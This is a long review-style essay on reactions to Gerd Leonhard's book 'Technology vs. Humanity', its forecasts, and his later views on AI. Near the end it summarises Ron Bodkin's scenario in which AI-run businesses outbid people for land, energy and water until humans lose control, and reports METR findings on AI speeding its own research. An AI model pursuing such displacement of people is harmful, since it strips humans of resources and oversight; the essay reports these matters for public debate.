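The fullest criticism came from David Wood, who organises the discussion group London Futurists. He hosted Leonhard at an event for the book's publication in September 2016, and days later posted *Two cheers for "Technology vs. Humanity"* (2016) on his blog, dw2.

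Wood gave his first cheer for the book's examples of accelerating change, and thought Leonhard "may well be right" that humanity will change more in 20 years than in the previous 300. He gave a louder second cheer for Leonhard's call to weigh technologies before adopting them. He praised the sequence of magic, manic and toxic, and the idea of a "Humanity Protection Agency" that would restrain technology companies as the US Environmental Protection Agency restrains polluters. He withheld the third cheer because he thought Leonhard's advice would make things "dangerously hard for humanity".

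Wood is a transhumanist and hopes for a "Humanity+" future, in which technology makes people healthier, kinder and wiser. In his February 2017 summary, Leonhard also wrote that "humanity plus (or with) technology" would be a good outcome. But Leonhard wanted people to stay as they are and have better tools.

That difference explains Wood's main complaint, that Leonhard takes too rosy a view of human nature. Wood agrees that people should not hand a task to a machine just because the machine is more predictable. Leonhard wants to protect creativity, emotion and unpredictability, but Wood points out that people are also vengeful, tribal and short-sighted. He writes that "our foibles should terrify us" when powerful weapons are everywhere and the planet is warming.

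He draws on a 2012 article by the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson, who argue that people's moral instincts evolved for life in small groups with primitive tools and have not kept up with technologies that affect the whole planet and later generations. They therefore want research into drugs, genetic selection and devices that might strengthen moral motivation, alongside ordinary moral education. Leonhard starts from nearly the same premise, that technology grows exponentially while humans remain linear. But in the prologue to *Technology vs. Humanity*, Leonhard adds that humans will "hopefully" stay that way, whereas Savulescu and Persson see the failure to change as the danger.

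Leonhard does not discuss human vices in his 2017 summary, but the book partly addresses them. Swearengen reports that Leonhard would put potentially catastrophic technologies under people of proven practical wisdom, and would not let developers, corporations or military bureaucrats supervise them. This would work only if such people could be found and everyone else deferred to them. Wood's remedy has a similar difficulty. Somebody with ordinary human flaws would have to decide what counts as moral improvement, and the people who most need it are probably the least likely to volunteer.

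Wood also accuses Leonhard of dogmatically dismissing what technology could do for empathy, creativity and intuition. He cites robots that help children with autism, and quotes the clinical psychologist Lucy Maddox, who thinks some apps can offer people useful findings from psychology. Leonhard can answer part of this criticism, because he denies that machines can be compassionate, and Wood's examples require only that they help people. A robot can teach a child to read faces without feeling anything, and it is then a tool in Leonhard's sense.

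Leonhard also softened one of the claims that Wood disputes. Wood took him to mean that no computer would ever hold a two-year-old's attention, but in the 2017 summary Leonhard says that a supercomputer "currently" cannot follow or understand a toddler. He has no such answer for technology that would change character directly, such as a drug that made an irritable father more patient. In *Technology vs. Humanity*, he writes that people should not "mend, fix, upgrade, or even eradicate what makes us human", which would rule out the drug if a bad temper is part of being human.

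Wood's best example of dogmatism comes from virtual reality. Leonhard writes that the smells, sounds and sights of a crowded bazaar in Mumbai are a thousand times more intense than anything the most advanced gadgetry "could ever hope to simulate". Wood objects to the word "ever", and Leonhard's own growth rate supports the objection. If virtual reality improved as fast as Leonhard says technology in general does, doubling every 12 to 24 months, it would close a thousandfold gap in ten doublings, or 10 to 20 years. Leonhard could argue instead that even a vivid simulation of the bazaar has no real people in it. That would fit his view of machines as simulators, but it is a different claim from the one he made about intensity.

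### Test-tube babies and artificial wombs

Wood compares Leonhard with the people who feared in vitro fertilisation (IVF). In a poll for *Life* in the early days of IVF research, 39% of women and 45% of men doubted that a child conceived this way would "feel love for family". Someone left a note on a Californian fertility doctor's car claiming that test-tube babies had no souls. In 1978 the bioethicist Leon Kass warned that the idea of "the humanness of our human life" was at stake, and Wood finds Leonhard's warnings strongly similar. Society then accepted IVF without much difficulty, and many couples found great joy in the children it gave them.

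The comparison with IVF shows that a confident warning about lost humanness can be wrong. But it is only one case, and Wood chose it knowing how it had turned out. IVF also changes only how a pregnancy begins, whereas a brain implant would stay with its owner and might leave her dependent on the company that maintains it. Leonhard does not discuss the comparison in his summary. He could fairly reply that he differs from Kass because he supports editing human genes to defeat disease.

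Leonhard is much closer to Kass on ectogenesis, growing a baby in an artificial womb. He writes that it would be "utterly dehumanising and detrimental" for a baby to be born this way, and at the London event he called it "jerk tech". In the pub afterwards, several women said only a man could be so high-handed about it. They were unsure whether they would use an artificial womb themselves but wanted the option kept open.

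Leonhard gives no reason for opposing artificial wombs in the sentence that Wood quotes, and he does not mention them in his summary. The right to remain natural that he proposes would let any woman refuse an artificial womb without denying one to a woman born without a uterus. He could have made a better case from his fear of a "wired or fired" world by arguing that, once artificial wombs were common, employers might begin to resent paying for natural pregnancies.

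### The dispute over transhumanism

Finally, Wood argues that Leonhard misdescribes transhumanism. Leonhard calls transhumanism the scariest of all present options and writes of its "lemming-like rush to the edge of the universe". In reply, Wood cites the transhumanists' own texts. Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, wrote of becoming posthuman through the "responsible use of science". Max More, in a 1999 letter to Mother Nature, proposed to reshape human emotions "cautiously yet boldly". Four of the eight clauses in the Transhumanist Declaration deal with risks, including the possible loss of everything people value.

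Leonhard had some basis for describing a rush. His prologue quotes *The Transhumanist Wager*, a 2013 novel by Zoltan Istvan, who ran for US president in 2016. The quoted passage includes the line "We are the future, like it or not" and a demand for resources for the strongest and brightest in society. But a novel is poor evidence of what a movement believes, and Leonhard could have quoted Bostrom, whom he lists among his influences. Wood's documents have a weakness too, because a declaration records what its supporters intend, which may differ from what a company selling longer life will do.

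Leonhard put his objection more carefully in the 2017 summary, where he complained of an "automatic assumption" that people already know the limits of humanity and should dismantle them. Wood's reply does not answer this version, because a transhumanist can be as cautious as Wood wishes and still make that assumption.

Wood also mentions "many other errors of fact" in the book without listing them, and guesses that Leonhard rushed it. Leonhard wrote in his announcement of 18 months of intense writing, although he told Umbrello that he had fitted the work around a "crazy speaking schedule".

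The argument continued in a debate on 23 April 2020 with Calum Chace, a transhumanist who writes about AI. Leonhard (2020), in *Join us for the Transhumanist vs. Humanist Online Debate with Calum Chace*, describes him as a colleague and friend who rejects many of his core messages. Leonhard (2020), in *Here are the videos, audio, images and polls from our live debate*, lists four disagreements:

- **What people are.** Leonhard held that humans are not just data, and Chace that organisms are algorithms. If Chace is right, empathy is an algorithm too, and Leonhard's contrast between algorithms and androrithms loses its basis.
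- **What to transcend.** Leonhard wanted people to transcend technology and leave humanity alone. Chace wanted them to transcend human limitations.
- **What matters.** Leonhard chose humanity and Chace chose minds, which might matter just as much in some other kind of body.
- **When to go ahead.** Leonhard defended the precautionary principle. Chace would adopt a technology that solves a big problem unless people can confidently forecast significant harm.

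It is hardest to make confident forecasts while a technology is new, so Chace's rule would allow most inventions when they are easiest to stop. Leonhard also simplified his position, at least for the debate, since in the book he favours a middle course.

### Three academic reviews

Jack Swearengen, a retired professor at Washington State University Vancouver, strongly recommended the book despite his objection to its mathematics. He thought Leonhard had conveyed the size and urgency of the problem, offered "semi-tangible" proposals and appealed for action rather than another forum. He added that if the matter was as urgent as Leonhard believed, no book could be enough and somebody should run a massive marketing campaign. He thought the church might do it if it were not "sleepwalking".

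Swearengen also found little about the environment beyond geo-engineering and a forecast of abundant food and energy. He listed climate change, scarce clean water, the extinction of species and the loss of farmland among the threats missing from the book. In his 2017 summary, Leonhard mentions climate change as a problem that technology might halt or reverse, but he still does not consider whether technological growth could make it worse.

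Leonhard's omission of existing methods damages his argument more. Swearengen observes that Leonhard does not mention technology assessment (the systematic study of a technology's likely effects), intelligent trial and error, or professional codes of ethics. All three are attempts at the middle course he wants. He needed to explain why they had failed or build on them, and he does neither in the later summary.

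Swearengen, a Presbyterian elder, also objects that Leonhard rules out religious approaches because they "are not universal and are often regressive". Swearengen has written a book on the subject, owns at least 25 others, and believes that secular reasoning cannot answer Leonhard's questions. He notes that Leonhard says people will be held responsible for their decisions, but not to whom. In Leonhard's defence, a world council's rules should not rest on one faith, because Buddhists, Christians and atheists would all need to be able to accept them. But the council could still learn from what theologians have written.

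The other two academic reviewers mostly summarise. Hajoš (2019) calls the style readable, treats the chapter on automation as central and finds the conclusion "not very enthusiastic". Abdullah Akman's *Gerd Leonhard (2020). Technology vs Humanity* (2025) goes through the Turkish edition almost chapter by chapter. Akman concludes that individuals and corporations will decide whether the good or the bad side of digitalization wins, which leaves out the governments and the world council that Leonhard relies on.

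### Readers on Goodreads

By February 2026, readers had given the book 388 ratings on the book review site Goodreads, with a mean of about 3.7 out of five stars. There were 94 ratings of five stars, 134 of four, 110 of three, 37 of two and 13 of one. The pages for the Turkish edition, *Teknolojiye Karşı İnsanlık*, and the Spanish edition, *Tecnología versus Humanidad*, show identical figures, so Goodreads evidently pools the editions.

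People who rate books are self-selected, and those who pick up a book with this title may already worry about technology. One reviewer discovered it at a technology conference, and another had to read it for a college class. The 40 written reviews are also not all independent, since Leonardo Longo's 2022 review shares whole phrases with the article in Morning Future.

Many readers were grateful for the questions Leonhard raised. Artur Coelho, writing in Portuguese, said that futurists seldom ask whether people should do what they can do, and found the book more level-headed than its title. Toby Newton enjoyed it but noticed that Leonhard gives many reasons for anxiety and then ends each chapter by cheerfully declaring himself an optimist. Newton suspected that futurists have to stay upbeat to sell their work.

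Some readers lost patience with the writing. One called the short book "frustratingly repetitive in places" and wished it were half as long. Others wanted better evidence. Winston Liu, who also checked some of the dated forecasts, found "a lot of hypotheticals without the supporting evidence". Jan Hargas gave up because Leonhard raised questions without exploring them, such as whether Skype calls should replace visits to Grandma. Gabrielson was glad that the book left questions open, as a manifesto may, but its factual claims still need support.

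Jonathan Cook liked the central argument but thought an "inflated sense of urgency" weakened it. Leonhard writes that people are "not quite" at the point of staying home while cyborg doubles live their lives for them, and Cook replied that they were nowhere near it. But another reviewer that month, John, felt that some changes were coming even faster than Leonhard expected, and deleted Google's new Allo assistant without ever using it.

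Cook's more serious criticism is that Leonhard names human strengths such as creativity and emotion but never describes them in detail. Zarathustra Goertzel suggested that this matters because people tend to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a computer can do it, and Leonhard seemed to reverse the habit by no longer counting whatever machines can do as truly human. If humanity were defined this way, every advance in software would shrink what counts as human, even if people had not changed. A reader called Shoti, who has glasses and dental fillings, already felt "artificially-improved" but no less human.

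Shoti also found the proposed remedies implausible, including warning stickers on software and a world council to create digital rights. Another reader, Bruno, doubted that countries unable to cooperate on climate change would manage a global ethics initiative. Shoti was surprised that Leonhard did not mention the General Data Protection Regulation, which the European Union had adopted in April 2016, a few months before the book came out. The regulation gave people enforceable rights over their personal data without the need for a world council.

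## The forecasts and Leonhard's views ten years later

In the eleventh chapter of *Technology vs. Humanity*, Leonhard imagines the years up to 2030 and dates several of the scenes. Courtney Gabrielson, reviewing the book for the IAPP, places one of them, the claim that by 2028 "free will is only for the rich", in the future "if we get it wrong", which makes it a warning rather than a forecast. Elsewhere Leonhard writes "soon" or "eventually" instead of naming a year. Some of his most striking numbers come from other sources, including Kurzweil, the computer scientist Vernor Vinge, the network company Cisco and a 2013 Oxford study of jobs.

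| Forecast | Whose | Due | Record at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everything sold as a service, with growing abundance | Leonhard | 2020 | True of music and much software, not of homes or food |
| Software "clones" that imitate their owners | Leonhard | 2022 | On sale, but late |
| Brain implants start spreading worldwide | Leonhard | 2024 | Medical use only |
| Free will only for the rich | Leonhard | 2028 | Not yet due |
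| Gene editing and bioengineering tackle major diseases | Leonhard | 2030 | Not yet due |
| A genome for under $50 | Leonhard | "quickly" | About $80 in early 2025 |
| Electric cars charged once a year | Leonhard | "eventually" | Daily or weekly charging |
| The big record labels cease to exist | Leonhard | No date | Universal, Sony and Warner still lead the market |
| The means to create superhuman intelligence | Vinge | 2023 | Not met on time |
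| 52% of people online | Cisco | 2020 | Met by 2019 |
| Computers surpass one brain's processing power | Kurzweil | 2025 | Met, on Leonhard's figure for the brain |
| Up to 50% of jobs automatable | Oxford study | About 2033 | Not yet due |

Readers disagreed about the early dates. On Goodreads, Winston Liu wrote in August 2021 that few of the predictions for 2020 and 2022 seemed to have come true. Çağatay Abay would have added at least ten years to each date, because a technology can exist long before it finds a place in people's lives. Daniel Eduardo wrote in March 2021 that the predictions were very accurate. The forecast for 2020 is compatible with all three views because "nearly everything" has no threshold, so someone who streams music and rents software but owns a car and a flat could judge it right or wrong.

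The 2028 warning is even vaguer, but part of it can be tested if free will includes being able to refuse tracking. In November 2023 Meta began charging Europeans €9.99 a month to use Facebook without personalised advertising, which is a small version of what Leonhard feared. In April 2025 the European Commission fined the company €200 million over the choice it had offered between paying and accepting personalised advertising.

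The first gene-editing treatment is also already in use. British and American regulators approved Casgevy, a CRISPR therapy for sickle cell disease, in late 2023. Its American list price of $2.2 million gives some force to the question in the book's prologue about whether the rich will live forever while the poor cannot afford malaria pills.

Whether Kurzweil's date counts as a success depends on how much computing a brain does. Leonhard put it at ten quadrillion calculations per second in his 2017 summary. China's Sunway TaihuLight, the fastest supercomputer in mid-2016, managed 93 quadrillion. By Leonhard's figure, then, computers had passed the brain before he published his book, which says that they "simply do not have the power". Other estimates vary enormously. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought one quadrillion operations per second would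 probably be enough to match a brain, but left a small chance that it would take a million times as many.

In *Technology Could Bring Heaven on Earth, or Create Hell*, Pellissier (2016) asked Leonhard why he predicted conscious AI by 2027. Leonhard replied that he did not. He expected only the processing power, which he thought would arrive even before 2025.

*The Future of Employment* (2013), an Oxford study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of American jobs were in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two, but it did not estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate. *Technology vs. Humanity* rounds the figure to "up to 50%" and reports it as jobs that could be "automated away".

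### Leonhard's own review

On 11 August 2026, Leonhard published a review of the book's forecasts, *Technology vs Humanity Gerd Leonhard Reality Check, 10 years* (Leonhard, 2026), for which he used several AI models to compare the book with the present. He warns that the models often could not tell his own forecasts from ones he had quoted, and calls the results "at least partly obfuscated". The review is therefore neither independent nor, by his own account, reliable. It is still informative, because he concedes some clear misses.

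It gives a "major yes" to the forecast that AI would routinely outpace human scientists, citing the 2024 Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. Those prizes went to people, for early work on neural networks and for predicting and designing proteins. The prizes show that AI had become a valuable scientific tool, which is a weaker claim. The verdict may well be right, but supporting it would require comparing what scientists and machines can each do.

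The review also gives a major yes to the forecast of "HelloMe", a personal clone in the cloud that would imitate its owner's conversation and emotions by 2022. It calls the forecast "spot on" and cites employee clones shown at the CES electronics fair in 2026. Leonhard was right about the product, but he got the timing wrong, since the fair took place four years after his date.

The forecasts that missed were about brain implants and basic income. The book expected implants and "cognitive cloud extensions" to start spreading globally by 2024. Neuralink implanted its first patient that year and had a dozen or more patients by 2026, but the devices restored movement and speech to people who had lost them, and nobody was buying one to think faster. According to the review, the forecast that automation would force at least twelve countries to adopt a full basic income was also too optimistic.

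Leonhard predicted that humanity would change more in 20 years than in the previous 300. The review calls this correct "until now", although the 20 years don't end until 2036.

In September, Leonhard ran a second check, again using AI tools, on a speech he gave to Mercedes-Benz's van division in 2016 (Leonhard, 2026, *Gerd Leonhard Keynote Mercedes Benz 2016 Audit Review*). He had said that within five to seven years people might never drive without a computer driving for them. The audit rates this as partly right because Waymo's driverless taxis now provide more than 500,000 paid rides a week, while most private cars only assist their drivers. Its rating on electric cars is too lenient. Leonhard had suggested they would be charged once a month, which did not happen, but the audit lists this error under "range nuance" within a "major hit".

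### Faster software, slower genomes and batteries

Leonhard's belief in steady doubling has held up best in AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026) found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks drawn largely from software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. Leonhard expected technological power to double every 12 to 24 months, so on this measure he was too cautious.

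Leonhard was probably too cautious about recursion as well. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the gain to AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Leonhard had no such evidence in 2016.

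Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet…* (October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Both companies' findings can be true, since they may use AI differently and their measures differ. DeepMind's position also seems unsettled. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

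Genome sequencing, by contrast, has become much cheaper, but more slowly than Leonhard forecast. The prologue of *Technology vs. Humanity* puts the price at about $800 in 2016 and expects it to fall "quickly" below $50, which would take four halvings. Leonhard based the forecast on a pace that, by his own figures, meant a halving every seven months, so the price would have reached $50 by the end of 2018. In February 2025 the American company Ultima Genomics advertised a genome for $80, a price that covers the chemicals but not the staff or the interpretation. That tenfold fall over eight and a half years means the price halved about every 31 months.

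Car batteries show why some quantities cannot keep doubling. Leonhard expected drivers to charge once a week, then once a month and eventually once a year. According to the Mercedes audit, typical batteries hold 60 to 90 kilowatt-hours. A car that covers 10,000 miles a year at 0.3 kilowatt-hours a mile would need 3,000 kilowatt-hours, or 40 full charges of a 75 kilowatt-hour battery, so Leonhard was right about weekly charging. But a battery big enough for the whole year would weigh around 18 tonnes at the present six kilograms or so per kilowatt-hour, and drivers who can plug in at home have little reason to want one.

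His forecasts about technology inside the body have fared no better than those about cars. In his interview with AESC, Leonhard expected science fiction to become possible in roughly ten years and mentioned nanobots that would clean cholesterol from his blood, but doctors still cannot prescribe them. In the same answer, he said that people would tell a device to book a flight, which AI assistants can now do. Unlike medical nanobots, software needs no clinical trial, and a company can update a billion copies overnight.

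### Jobs

According to Hajoš's summary, the book's chapter on the near future describes a world in which hundreds of millions of people are out of work and basic income is necessary. Nothing like that has happened, though young workers have reason to worry.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Head Topics (November 2026) reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring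 substantially.

The Canadian study also found that youth hiring had fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. This is a reason for caution about the other two studies, because a weak economy can hurt beginners everywhere and hurt some occupations more than others. Even if AI explains the whole American gap, employers are mostly hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing experienced staff. Leonhard's main example of automation was instead millions of drivers losing their work. His proposed tax on companies that shed large numbers of employees would not apply to an employer that only stops recruiting graduates.

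Leonhard has nonetheless become more definite. In slides for a talk in Cyprus, Leonhard (2025) describes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, as "systematic job destruction". That may prove right about AGI, but the employment figures so far do not show such destruction.

### Empathy and persuasion

Leonhard was certain in 2016 that machine intelligence would lack emotional intelligence for the foreseeable future. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) tested a closely related claim in four experiments with 556 participants. The participants read descriptions of personal experiences, with replies from a chatbot and from people. They rated the chatbot's replies as more compassionate, even when the human replies came from trained crisis responders and when they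 knew which replies were the chatbot's. However, they were judging messages to someone else, and a person in distress might judge differently.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies that asked 6,282 participants about their own troubles. AI wrote the replies, and the researchers labelled them as written by a human or by AI. People rated a reply as more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written it. When they wanted emotional engagement, they consistently chose a human over a machine.

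So Leonhard was wrong about how well software could perform. David Wood, who had complained on dw2 that the book dismissed technology's emotional uses, was closer to the truth. But the second set of experiments supports Leonhard's view that people want someone who cares, not just the right words. It also supports his fear of being cheated, because a false label was enough to comfort people.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reports a similar result for persuasion. AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Canvassing depends partly on reading people, which Leonhard had counted among human strengths.

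These experiments measure ratings, choices and gifts, so a system without feelings would score the same as one with feelings if both wrote the same words. The results therefore don't test Leonhard's claim that machines can only simulate compassion, but they weaken his reassurance that employers would need people to supply the empathy.

### Laws and councils

In the January 2016 interview, Leonhard told Pellissier that in ten years the struggle would be how to disconnect. This is one of his better forecasts. France enacted a right to disconnect in August 2016, a month before the book came out, so the book did not influence the law. Since 2017, French companies with at least 50 employees have had to negotiate over this right. Since August 2024, Australian employees may ignore messages outside working hours unless the refusal is unreasonable. Both laws are narrower than Leonhard's proposal,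 which would also let insured drivers switch off tracking.

Some of the prohibitions in the European Union's AI Act (2024) resemble Leonhard's. Since February 2025 the Act has banned software that predicts, from profiling alone, whether someone will commit a crime, which was one of his worries. It also bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, whether distortion is the "objective" or the "effect". This avoids a weakness in Leonhard's rule against technology whose primary goal is addiction, which would require a regulator to prove what the company intended.

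The closest equivalent to Leonhard's Global Digital Ethics Council is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, despite American opposition. The panel publishes assessments of the evidence on non-military AI. It is not allowed to prescribe policy and has no power to inspect laboratories.

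Leonhard now wants a global council of about that size. He told Jazdzewski, in *Tech for Humanity with Gerd Leonhard*, that its 30 or 40 members "would not necessarily run things" but would advise, for example, that unlimited editing of the human genome was a bad idea. The council in the book, as Hajoš described it, would limit and monitor technology. An advisory council is easier to achieve, but it would still differ from the UN panel by judging what people ought to do as well as reporting what is known.

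### From 90/10 to an "AI emergency"

In October 2016, soon after the book came out, *Wired* published Leonhard's open letter to the Partnership on AI, according to WordDisk's *Gerd Leonhard*. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft had announced the partnership a month earlier to work out good practice for AI among themselves. Leonhard's essay *Too much of a good thing can be a very bad thing* (2021) is about how to keep exponential progress beneficial.

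His demands had hardened by November 2025, when Müller (2025) interviewed him for a sponsored supplement of the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*. In *Es ist für eine Regulierung der Superintelligenz nicht zu spät*, he said that engineers should not build the AI with an IQ of 50,000 he had imagined in the book, because nobody could undo it. He thought regulation was still possible but might not be by 2030, and proposed a legal limit on the performance of chips that could make superintelligence possible. He compared this limit to the rules that keep certain reactors out of civilian use.

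A chip limit is more concrete than anything in the book, because inspectors can enforce it by counting chips, whereas wisdom cannot be measured. But a laboratory can link many permitted chips together, so the rule would also have to cover the size of the cluster. Leonhard thought only the UN could take on global regulation, and that it might need rebuilding first.

The 2016 prologue names human genome editing and AI as the two "primary game changers". Leonhard now uses genome editing as his example of successful control. He told Müller that standards and laws allow therapy and forbid breeding a "superbaby", while AI has nothing comparable. His main disagreement used to be with transhumanists, over what people should become. In a talk to London Futurists on 31 January 2026, which he summarises in *Gerd's talk on the Good / Bad Future* (2026), he instead criticised an AGI arms race and the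 decline of American democracy, and urged Europe to take the lead.

By autumn he was speaking of an "AI emergency". On 14 September, in *How AI Could End Humanity* (2026), he recommended an essay by Ron Bodkin on how too much AI could end humanity without any machine rebelling. In Bodkin's scenario, leaders who follow AI advice outcompete those who overrule it. AI then takes over most work, and the businesses it runs outbid people for land, energy and water, until the poorest cannot pay for what they need to live. This is close to Leonhard's earlier sequence, in which convenience leads to abdication, but Bodkin adds competition as a pressure to hand decisions to AI.

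In *Gerd Leonhard Humanity Technology Where We Stand on AI*, Leonhard (2026) sees the emergency in laboratories that try to replace human wisdom with machine logic. He calls giving autonomous AI authority over power grids, financial systems or weapons "the peak of confusion". He complains that investors put huge sums into data centres while education and the future of work get very little.

His remedy for lost wages has also changed. The book discussed basic income and automation taxes. In a Barcelona speech on 17 November, which he describes in *Gerd Leonhard Keynote Metafuturo 2026*, he argued that if AI "owns" the work, all citizens must own some of the AI. A shareholder's income can grow with the machines' profits, which gives ownership an advantage over his tax credit for employing people, since the credit costs more as machines get cheaper. He has yet to explain how citizens would acquire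 the shares or who would pay for them.

He has also softened his position on machine consciousness. He wrote in the 2016 prologue that machines will "never" exist in the world as people do. Ten years later he repeated to Jazdzewski that machines do not exist and only simulate existence, but he said it was "possible, probably" that people could eventually teach one to be conscious. He opposed trying, because people would quickly lose control. His old prohibition makes more sense if conscious machines are possible, but that possibility weakens his claim that the difference between people and machines is permanent.

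Leonhard is about as optimistic as he was ten years ago. In 2016 he thought 90% of technology's possibilities could turn out well, and in the Jazdzewski interview he called today's possibilities "ninety-five percent good". In the same conversation he predicted a collapse by about 2050 if countries simply raced one another, and thought it quite likely that an AI would first wreck the economy for three weeks. These views are compatible because the 95% refers to what technology could do, such as curing cancer, rather than what governments and companies might do with it. He expects a disaster to bring them to an agreement, much as damage to the ozone layer led to the Montreal Protocol.
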